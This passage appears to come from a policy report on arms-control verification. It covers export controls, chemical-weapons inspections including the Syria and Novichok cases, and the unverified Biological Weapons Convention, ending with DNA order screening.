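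UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, extended export controls to countries outside the supplier regimes. It requires every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups, and to control exports, goods in transit and end users. Unlike the NSG's guidelines, the resolution is legally binding. If Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates had already had the laws it requires, they could have used them against the network's companies.

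Some governments complained that the Council's 15 members were legislating for everyone else. The larger difficulty is that a poor country the Council orders to control its exports still needs trained customs officers and the money to pay them.

### Whether a state can manage without imports

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that even perfectly enforced export controls would now miss the main danger. Kemp is a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former State Department adviser. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and manufacturing skills have since improved almost everywhere. Kemp studied centrifuge development in 20 countries and, as quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), found that 14 had succeeded "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". He thought many or most developing countries could now do the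 same. He also found that today's policies would not have stopped the earlier programmes, according to MIT News' *Rethinking nuclear security efforts*.

Kemp adds that secret centrifuge plants are very hard to detect. If a state can build one without buying anything suspicious abroad, export controls will neither stop the programme nor reveal it. He therefore wants governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons. Peter Jenkins replied in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that the choice between restricting supply and reducing demand has divided American specialists since 1945, and that one article was unlikely to settle it.

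Libya's experience supports the case for export controls. Libya had money, foreign designs and years of help from Khan's network, yet by the end of 2003 it had only a few small groups of centrifuges and reported having enriched no uranium. It had so few engineers that it depended on what others would sell it. Iran was much more capable, but it still took about 20 years to go from deciding to develop centrifuges in 1985 to enriching uranium at its Natanz plant in 2006. Export controls were part of the reason, but Iran also had management problems and suspended enrichment for a time while negotiating with European governments.

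Controls also limit the quality of the centrifuges a state can build. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Urenco's early models did at most one unit of enrichment work a year, and that by 2004 its best designs were approaching 100. A state that can build only the earliest type would need about a hundred times as many centrifuges to match the output of those designs. It could still make a bomb, as Kemp argues, but it would need more parts, more workers or more time.

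Delay gives other governments more years to discover a programme and respond before it succeeds. Refused applications can also help them discover it sooner, because they show who has been trying to buy what. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tells its members to be especially cautious about sensitive sales to countries where several members have refused particular buyers.

Kemp's history is strong evidence that export controls can't be relied on to stop a competent and determined state. It is less informative about states that considered the cost and never started, because they left no centrifuge programme to study. Controls are therefore best understood as a way to slow most programmes and expose some.

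### The charge that the groups are cartels

Governments outside the NSG have long complained that a club of rich exporters decides what poorer countries may buy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, but the NSG writes its rules in private meetings to which most of them are not invited. The document circulated by the IAEA acknowledges the complaint, but says that the group has no mechanism for limiting supply and that members have refused listed goods to few parties to the treaty. Almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

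The NSG's 48 members compete for contracts, and most of them import nuclear goods under the same conditions as everyone else, so the group is not much like an ordinary cartel, whose members restrict sales to raise prices. The rule against undercutting still has a commercial purpose. When a government refuses a licence, the firm that loses the sale does not want a foreign rival to take the order, and the government would find refusals harder to defend if that kept happening.

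The complaint about fairness is harder to answer, mostly because of India. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its 1974 nuclear test led to the creation of the NSG. India tested again in 1998. Under the 1992 rule, members could not sell India reactors or fuel because it refused safeguards on its military facilities. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India by consensus. Members may now supply its civilian plants under safeguards. In return, India separated those plants from its military ones, promised to sign an Additional Protocol, tightened its own export controls and continued its moratorium on tests.

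Supporters could say that the deal put more Indian reactors under inspection and persuaded India, a potential supplier, to cooperate. But many countries had given up nuclear weapons to qualify for the same trade, and India was allowed to trade while keeping its weapons. Pakistan has asked for similar treatment without success. The exemption also weakened the NSG's claim to apply the same rule to everyone, its best defence against the charge of being a club.

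### Consensus since 2022

The supplier regimes decide by consensus, so a single member can block a new entry on a control list or keep out a new member. Russia belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, but not to the Australia Group. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI report that Russia has been vetoing additions to the lists of all three regimes it belongs to. Russia has also kept Montenegro out of Wassenaar, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

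Other members have adopted the blocked controls themselves. In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced licence requirements for several semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing products, but exempted exports to countries that adopted equivalent rules. France, Germany, the Netherlands and other EU states wrote national control lists, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*.

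The EU followed with a list that binds all its members. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* notes that the November 2025 version included products that EU governments had endorsed but the regimes had failed to agree on. The next version, which covers more chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips, took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). Britain scheduled similar changes for 1 December, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

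The old groups still work to some extent. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that members updated the lists again that December. Bromley and Maletta note that Wassenaar meetings also gave governments a place to discuss controls they later adopted separately. The United States reportedly restricted its officials' travel to these meetings in 2025. Bromley and Maletta worry more about governments that use export controls as bargaining chips. The United States has done so in trade talks with China, and China has limited exports of critical minerals to retaliate against the United States and to punish Japan. If buyers come to see a refusal to export as a move in a trade war, other governments have less reason to respect it.

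Smaller coalitions can act faster than the full groups, but they leave more suppliers outside. Because export rules differ between EU countries, an exporter can also move a product to a country that does not control it and ship it from there, which the Commission calls "forum shopping". WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes this problem and how Western components still reach Russian weapons factories through intermediaries in countries such as China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. After one night of attacks in October 2025, President Zelensky said that Russia had used 549 weapons containing nearly 103,000 foreign parts, or almost 190 each.

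Many of the parts that get through despite export controls and wartime sanctions are common electronic components. Factories produce them in huge numbers and dealers resell them around the world, so refusing to license one sale stops very little. By contrast, only a few firms make the most advanced chipmaking machines, and those firms' governments can track each machine to its buyer.

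## Declarations and inspections in the chemical industry

Many ingredients of chemical weapons are ordinary industrial goods, at least as hard to track as the electronic parts that reach Russian weapons factories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, reported that 123 states traded about 540,000 tonnes of chemicals from just one of the treaty's lists in 2022 (OPCW, 2024). The convention has to let this trade continue while giving other governments a reasonable chance of noticing if someone uses the chemicals to make weapons.

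### A ban defined by purpose

The convention's general purpose criterion treats any toxic chemical, and the ingredients for making it, as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. India's law on the convention, published by its national authority, NACWC, lists the permitted purposes: peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on poisoning people; and law enforcement, including riot control.

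It is therefore legal to treat water with chlorine but illegal to drop a cylinder of it on a town from a helicopter. The rule also covers unlisted poisons. In February 2026, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the director-general replied that it was irrelevant whether the poison was biological or synthetic, because any toxic chemical used to kill people is a chemical weapon.

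Inspectors can check which chemicals a plant makes and how much of each, but they cannot observe what the chemicals are intended for. The convention therefore has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and a further category for general chemical plants. The thresholds below come from NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* for Schedule 2, the Chemical Weapons Convention for Schedule 3, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) for general plants. The site counts come from the OPCW.

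| Category | What it covers | Yearly amount above which a site must report | Sites open to inspection, end of 2023 | Inspections in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve agents and others with very few peaceful uses | 100 g in a research laboratory | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and ingredients with some commercial uses | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 226 | 49 |
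| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry often makes in large quantities | 30 tonnes | 362 | 8 |
| General plants | Most other carbon-based chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 4,356 | 128 |

The lower threshold for general plants applies to elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas. A factory that already handles these elements safely would probably be easier to convert to making chemical weapons.

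### A year in Britain

Each member state has a national authority that collects reports from companies and sends them to the OPCW. Britain's authority is in the energy department and deals with about 350 organisations a year. Under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals must answer the authority's questions and admit inspectors. The authority tells the OPCW what these organisations did each year within 90 days of the year's end, and reports their plans for the next year before it begins.

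In 2025 one British organisation reported work with Schedule 1 chemicals, nine with Schedule 2 and none with Schedule 3. Another 66 reported making other organic chemicals in bulk, down from 153 in 1998. The British authority also licensed 11 organisations to use Schedule 1 chemicals for research or medicine, and allowed two of them to make the chemicals.

OPCW inspectors came to Britain five times that year. They visited three industrial plants, taking samples at one, and two facilities at the Porton Down defence laboratory. The Porton Down facilities were Britain's single small-scale facility for Schedule 1 chemicals and a site for storing and destroying old chemical weapons. The inspections left no unresolved issues. At three industrial visits a year, each of the 66 bulk producers could expect an inspection about once every 22 years.

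This is targeted monitoring on a fairly small scale. A company may have to fill in forms every year even if no one suspects it of wrongdoing, but most British people never deal with the system.

### What inspectors may see

A general plant gets five days' notice of an inspection, which normally lasts no more than 24 hours. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of scheduled chemicals. They seldom take samples for analysis. In 2023 they did so at one of the 196 industrial sites they inspected, compared with 11 of 241 in 2015. Most of the problems they found in 2023 concerned paperwork. After 116 inspections they recommended adding information to the declarations, and ten inspections raised issues that needed further attention.

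Chemical companies worry that inspectors will learn their recipes. The convention addresses this through managed access, which the IAEA's Additional Protocol also allows. The most detailed rules cover inspections of suspected sites. Under these rules, hosts may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may restrict chemical analysis to checking whether scheduled chemicals are present, so that the results do not reveal what else is in the mixture. They may also ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If they limit access, they must try to satisfy the inspectors in other ways.

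The inspectorate then has to protect what it learns. In *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the OPCW's deputy director-general described the organisation's secrecy rules as essential because the inspections are intrusive. One of the eight states that declared chemical weapons stockpiles has kept its name out of the OPCW's annual report, where it appears as "a State Party". The inspectorate also has to protect its files from hackers, and between October 2025 and March 2026 it blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails.

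### One visit in 34 years

At the 2023 rate, an average Schedule 1 site gets an inspection every two or three years and an average Schedule 2 site every four or five. A general plant would wait 34 years, and a Schedule 3 plant 45. The OPCW selects the plants in these last two groups partly at random and is less likely to choose one it has already visited. If every general plant had the same chance each year, one plant would have about a 26 per cent chance of an inspection within ten years. For a weapons programme that used five such plants, the chance of at least one visit in that time would be

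1 − (1 − 128/4,356)⁵⁰ ≈ 77%.

The inspectors would still have to notice something wrong in a day, after the plant had had five days to prepare.

The OPCW inspected 241 industrial sites a year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 in each of the two pandemic years, and 200 in 2025. It plans to inspect 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027, but warned in March that rising costs and insecurity might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme. Even if all the extra visits in 2027 went to general plants, their average wait for an inspection would still be about 25 years.

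Between inspections, the system relies mainly on governments, which are supposed to make chemical weapons a crime for everyone under their jurisdiction and punish companies that lie. According to OPCW (2026), 131 of 193 member states report having all the basic laws, 36 have only some, and 26 have reported none or sent no information. OPCW (2025) also reports that 20 of the 88 states that declared chemical activities for 2023 missed the deadline.

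Trade records provide another check, because the exporting and importing states should both report a large shipment. For 2022, the OPCW compared records of 835 shipments above the reporting threshold and found discrepancies in 592, or 71 per cent. Most probably had innocent causes, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January. But because discrepancies are so common, a single one is poor evidence of a crime. Export controls, including those of the Australia Group, give governments a separate chance to stop a suspicious sale.

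A state that wants chemical weapons for a war also needs munitions, storage and trained troops, and other governments may notice these even if inspectors never visit the factory that makes the chemicals. Nitze made a similar argument about hidden missiles.

### The declared stockpiles

The OPCW monitors weapons much more closely than industry. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The United States, the last to finish, processed its final munition on 7 July 2023. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while the plants were operating, and used cameras and other recording equipment to help monitor them. In 2023 they spent 2,572 inspector-days at three American plants, more than the 2,234 they spent on all 196 industrial sites they inspected.

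Fourteen states declared 97 production facilities. By the end of 2023 they had destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. Japan is still recovering and destroying munitions that its forces abandoned in China during the Second World War. By the end of January 2026 it had dealt with 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items.

This is an impressive amount of disarmament, but the figures cover only weapons and facilities that states declared.

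### Challenge inspections

Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state to check for undeclared weapons. The accused state cannot refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team enters the country. It can then keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours while it negotiates managed access with them, though they may monitor vehicles leaving.

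This comes close to the "anytime, anywhere" inspection that Washington refused to accept for its missiles. Managed access probably made it tolerable.

No member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments have made many accusations, but several risks probably discourage them from requesting an inspection. The accuser has to name a site, which may reveal how it got its information. A small laboratory could be moved or cleaned before inspectors got inside, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and help a guilty state claim innocence. The accused might also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. After nearly 30 years without a request, making the first would look like an extraordinary step.

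Challenge inspections may still deter some states from cheating, but there is no good way to measure this. People designing new treaties continue to include them. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the ways to find hidden computer chips.

### Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). Other countries removed the declared chemicals in 2014, and OPCW (2025) confirms that all of these chemicals have been destroyed.

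OPCW experts soon found gaps in the declaration. By the end of 2023 Syria had amended it 19 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities, many munitions and activities involving five more chemical agents. The experts had raised 26 issues by March 2026, and 19 were still open. Bashar al-Assad's government prevented full consultations from April 2021 until October 2023, mainly by refusing a visa to the team's lead technical expert. Inspectors already had the legal authority they needed, because a UN Security Council resolution required Syria to give them "immediate and unfettered access" to any site.

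Syrian forces meanwhile continued to use chemical weapons. They attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin in April 2017. OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped two cylinders of chlorine on Douma a year later, killing 43 people whom the investigators could name. Chlorine is not on any of the schedules, and Syria could lawfully possess it for treating water. OPCW investigators have identified Syrian government forces as users of chemical weapons in four reports, and Islamic State in a fifth.

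After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. The OPCW said more than 100 locations might have been involved in the old programme. By March 2026 its teams had visited 20 of them, and Syrian officials had handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. In January inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but learned that someone had removed them a month earlier. Syrian officials said the cylinders had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard.

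In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). Syria later found another production facility (Al-Monitor, 2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). The first missile followed in November (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible, partly because Israeli air strikes have hit some of the sites.

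The OPCW detected early that Syria's declaration was false, but it did not find the hidden weapons until it had access to the sites, the documents and people who had worked on the programme. None of this required monitoring the Syrian population.

Assad's attacks continued mainly because punishment failed. Other governments knew about the attacks on Khan Shaykhun and Douma within days, and the United States responded to both with air strikes. But in 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the mandate of the investigators who were then assigning blame. OPCW members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021, and they left the full conference of members to decide when to restore them (OPCW, 2025). Syria's state news agency reported in July 2026 that the Executive Council had adopted a decision restoring those rights (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges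 with broad international support*). Syria is also investigating suspects from the old programme, including several former major generals, according to the radio station Hit 96.7.

### The Novichok poisonings

Soviet chemists secretly developed the nerve agents known as Novichok. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, which included no Novichok. In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia survived a Novichok poisoning in Salisbury. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a poisoning with a different Novichok agent.

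Nobody detected the production of these agents in time to prevent the attacks. Routine industrial inspections are unlikely to find such production, because an assassin needs very little poison and a state can make it in a laboratory it has never declared. OPCW members added several groups of Novichok agents to Schedule 1 after Salisbury. The agent used on Navalny was not among them, but using it as a poison was still illegal under the general purpose criterion.

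Detection after the attacks worked much better. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the Salisbury poison within six weeks. British police traced suspects with the help of security cameras. These record everyone who passes, so a form of mass surveillance did help enforce the ban in this case, but only after the attack.

Britain charged three Russians, but Russia does not extradite its citizens. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats, and several imposed sanctions. At their 2021 conference, 55 member states issued a joint statement about Navalny's poisoning, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. None of them requested a challenge inspection.

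### Tear gas in Ukraine

CS, a tear gas that many police forces use legally, is the main chemical that the OPCW has confirmed on the battlefield in Ukraine. At the end of 2023, 137 member states had declared that they held tear gas or similar agents. The convention permits these agents for riot control but forbids them as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers under attack may mistake tear gas for a deadlier chemical and retaliate with one.

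Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using chemical weapons. OPCW teams made three visits at Ukraine's request and found CS, a tear gas, in battlefield samples, but they had no mandate to determine who had used it. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and imposed sanctions. Russia denied this, and in July 2025 it asked for OPCW assistance of its own. Russia and the OPCW were still discussing the terms in March 2026.

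Detecting the chemical has therefore been easier than identifying and punishing whoever was responsible. The inspectorate cannot open an investigation on its own initiative, as the director-general reminded members in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). In 2018 the members gave it a standing mandate to identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria, but they have not given it one for Ukraine.

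## The ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors

Nearly every state belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has no equivalent of the OPCW. The Soviet Union, which helped draft the treaty, violated it from the start.

### Promises without inspections

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons designed to deliver them. The rule on germs and toxins uses the same general purpose criterion as the Chemical Weapons Convention, and according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) it covers even undiscovered germs. The treaty does not restrict research as such, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine.

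The quantity of a biological agent is a poor guide to its purpose. With enough nutrients, one gram of bacteria becomes a tonne after 20 doublings. Biology therefore has no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity, and a state does not need to keep a stockpile between wars. The negotiators of 1971 did not try to solve this problem. The Soviet government refused to admit inspectors, and the Americans, who had already given up their own weapons, did not insist.

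A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can ask for consultations. Cuba did so in 1997, accusing the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft, and Russia did so in 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Neither consultation produced an agreed finding. A member can also complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Russia made the first such complaint in October 2022, but only Russia and China voted to investigate. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained. Any permanent member of the Council could veto an investigation of itself.

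Since 1987 members have also exchanged annual declarations about their high-security laboratories, defensive research and unusual outbreaks. Only about half the members submit one in a typical year, and nobody verifies the contents. The office in Geneva that collects them has four staff, compared with about 870 in the IAEA's safeguards department. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed increasing the Geneva office's staff to seven.

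The treaty leaves private offenders to national law. Under Britain's act of 1974 an offender can go to prison for life.

### Why the United States gave them up first

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. In November 1969, more than two years before any country signed the treaty, President Nixon renounced them and limited the army to defensive research. He renounced toxin weapons too the following February, and the army had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

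Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), describes an unusually thorough review. Officials thought that germ weapons acted too slowly and depended too much on the weather to be much use in battle. The country's nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that he would answer one with nuclear weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson, a former Harvard colleague of Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that germ weapons were cheap, so an American programme would show poorer countries how to threaten the United States.

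Nixon's advisers thought the weapons had some use, and trials at sea in the 1960s had suggested that they could work over large areas. But the United States had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it needed biological weapons less than its enemies did and gained if nobody developed them. Giving them up also had political advantages. Nixon was facing criticism over tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve agent trial.

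No foreign government had to enforce Nixon's order, but some CIA staff disobeyed it. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that they had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin.

### Biopreparat

In 1973, a year after signing the treaty, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made vaccines and other civilian products and also developed weapons at its institutes. Its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, later wrote that it had employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites, and that the whole programme, including the military laboratories, had employed about 60,000. Historians doubt some of Alibek's other claims, but agree that no country has had a larger biological weapons programme.

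Many people in the Soviet biological weapons program thought the Americans were cheating too. Alibek says he believed this until December 1991, when he toured the old American weapons sites and found that nobody was making weapons there.

The clearest outward sign of the programme came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed infected meat from private sellers, and the KGB, the Soviet security police, confiscated the hospital records. When the United States raised the outbreak in 1980, Soviet diplomats also blamed the meat. Livestock in the region did catch anthrax, and several Western scientists, including Meselson, found the explanation plausible. American intelligence suspected that the laboratory was the source but could not prove it.

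The cover story lasted until after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. Meselson then took a team to the city and plotted where each victim had been in early April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, as his team reported in the journal *Science* in 1994. Farther along the same line, animals had died in villages up to 50 km away. Infected meat would not have produced this pattern, which matched the wind direction recorded on 2 April.

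Other governments learned the size of the programme from a defector. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, contacted the British during a trip to Paris. Margaret Thatcher and the first President Bush raised his account privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In January 1991 American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites, knowing from Pasechnik what to look for. They left convinced that the programme was offensive, but without proof, because their hosts had cleaned up the sites and refused to answer some questions. Alibek, who had worked near the top of the programme, moved to the United States in 1992 and described it.

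Yeltsin ordered an end to the work that April. In September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to inspect one another's sites. The visits stopped within about two years, and the Russian army never opened its biological laboratories.

The Soviet Union was a police state. The KGB read citizens' mail, controlled foreign travel and kept informers in scientific institutes, and it used those powers to hide the violation. If the programme had 30,000 staff, as Alibek said, one senior defector in 16 years is a yearly rate of about one in 480,000. Scientists who could travel and talk to journalists might have exposed the programme sooner, although democracies have also kept large weapons projects secret.

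### Iraq's growth medium

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, when the Gulf War ceasefire required it to. By then it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and toxins. Foreign suppliers had sold it bacterial strains and equipment, often legally.

Iraq told UN inspectors that it had done only a little defensive research. They first visited Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant, in 1991, and Iraq told them that the plant made animal feed. In early 1995 the inspectors added up suppliers' records and found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so this was nearly two centuries' supply, and about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq admitted in July that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, but it admitted filling weapons with them only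 after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, defected in August. The inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

The inspectors could not have counted the bacteria, so they counted the nutrients used to grow them, relying on sellers' records that Iraq could not alter. They also had wide powers that the Security Council gave them after the Gulf War, but the convention gives nobody similar powers over its other members.

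### The attempt to add inspections

From 1995 to 2001 the convention's members negotiated a protocol to add inspections. The draft, about 200 pages long, would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to randomly chosen ones, and admit investigators at short notice if another member accused them of a violation.

In July 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected both the draft protocol and its general approach. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat, because thousands of legitimate sites have the equipment a weapons programme would use. It also argued that inspectors would learn American defence secrets and companies' trade secrets, a worry that drug companies shared. Supporters replied that regular visits would force a cheat to keep a consistent cover story for years, with some risk of exposure at each visit.

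The tours of Biopreparat support both sides. Experts could tell that something was wrong, but they had a defector's help and still came away without proof. Under Nitze's standard, a fair chance of noticing a programme the size of Biopreparat would have been very useful, and the same chance of noticing a small one much less so.

The negotiating group worked by consensus, so the American objection ended the talks. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that several delegations wanted to continue and could have done so under a different decision-making rule. The group's mandate still formally exists.

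Members did not agree to discuss verification again until 2022, when they set up a working group with 60 days of meetings over four years. The group works by consensus. In December 2025 it ran out of time on page 21 of a 29-page draft report, with about half the text agreed. Over a week in February 2026 the agreed share rose from roughly 60 to 75 per cent. By the end of the August session it had reached 93.5 per cent, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure includes passages that delegates accepted only informally, and none of the agreed text binds anyone until the whole report is adopted.

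Even a complete report would not create an inspectorate. In February delegates agreed that the convention's 2027 review conference should set up another working group, on compliance and verification. Under the 2025 draft, the new group would study on-site inspections, compulsory declarations and ways to investigate accusations, and would report to the following review conference, due in 2032. By August delegates had agreed on most of the topics it would study. They were still arguing about whether verification measures had to be legally binding and whether future bodies should also need consensus. Importing countries also wanted a way to challenge refusals of export licences. CBW Events reported that most delegations broadly supported the draft, and that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States also opposed several passages.

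The Italian ambassador, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

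### Why so few programmes are known

Although the treaty is weak, biological weapons never spread as widely as many commentators feared, and CBW Events credits it with a major part in this "underlying success". Besides those of the Soviet Union and Iraq, the best-documented programme since 1975 is South Africa's Project Coast, which made poisons for assassinations in the 1980s. Other programmes may be hidden, and American intelligence agencies now state that some countries have active offensive ones (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). But if dozens of states had built arsenals, more defectors and accidents would probably have revealed some of them.

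One explanation is that most people find deliberate infection morally disgusting. No government now boasts of having germ weapons, as several do of nuclear ones. This revulsion did not stop the Soviet leadership from running a germ weapons programme, but it helped make secrecy necessary, because a government that admitted to such a programme would have lost a great deal of support abroad.

Another explanation is that armies have little use for biological weapons. Commanders want to know when a weapon will take effect and whom it will hit, but a disease may take days to appear and then infect their own troops. That was part of Nixon's reasoning, and it probably explains why many states never tried to develop the weapons. This reasoning applies less to a government planning attacks on distant cities or crops, as the Soviet Union was, or to terrorists who do not mind an unpredictable result.

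In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), for which she interviewed veterans of the American and Soviet programmes, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that much of the work of making biological weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Teams hold this knowledge jointly and lose it when they break up. The new Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan received written procedures and experienced staff from elsewhere in the programme, but still needed several years to get the process to work. Iraq had money and trained scientists but produced fairly crude weapons.

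Secrecy makes biological weapons harder to develop, because managers who divide a project into sealed compartments stop their scientists from learning from one another. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the ban slows programmes even without inspectors, by driving them into secrecy.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a private group that failed to develop biological weapons. It had thousands of members, plenty of money and several trained scientists, and it tried from 1990 to make botulinum toxin and anthrax. In 1993 it sprayed what it thought was deadly anthrax from its building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have caught the disease. Geneticists later showed that the sect had used a strain from an animal vaccine. It had more success with chemical weapons, and in March 1995 its members killed more than a dozen people with sarin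 on the Tokyo underground.

Aum's failure fits the argument about tacit knowledge, but it is one case, and another group might have chosen better scientists. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a 2011 study, compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty. The case is weak evidence for mass surveillance, because an ordinary criminal investigation might have been enough to stop the sect. Neighbours had complained, and the police already had reasons to suspect the sect but hesitated to investigate a religious organisation.

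People who already have the skill pose a different problem. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's defensive laboratory. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists still doubt the finding. If the FBI was right, the sender was already on a short list of authorised staff.

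The three explanations may not hold equally well as technology improves. Revulsion need not weaken, but the shortage of skill may ease. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI design tools already reduce the specialised expertise needed for sophisticated biological design, so more people can do it. Someone who designs a sequence on a computer still needs the physical DNA, and most people buy it.

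### Checking orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can use software to compare each requested sequence with genes from dangerous germs and genes for toxins before they ship it. If the software finds a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA, then fill the order, refuse it or report it. DNA suppliers can therefore help control access even to viruses that buyers cannot get from any laboratory.

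DNA suppliers first screened orders voluntarily. In 2006 journalists bought a fragment of smallpox DNA by post without any serious check, and over the next few years the larger suppliers agreed on common rules. The American government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it told scientists with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screened, but in May 2025 a new administration ordered those rules replaced within 90 days.

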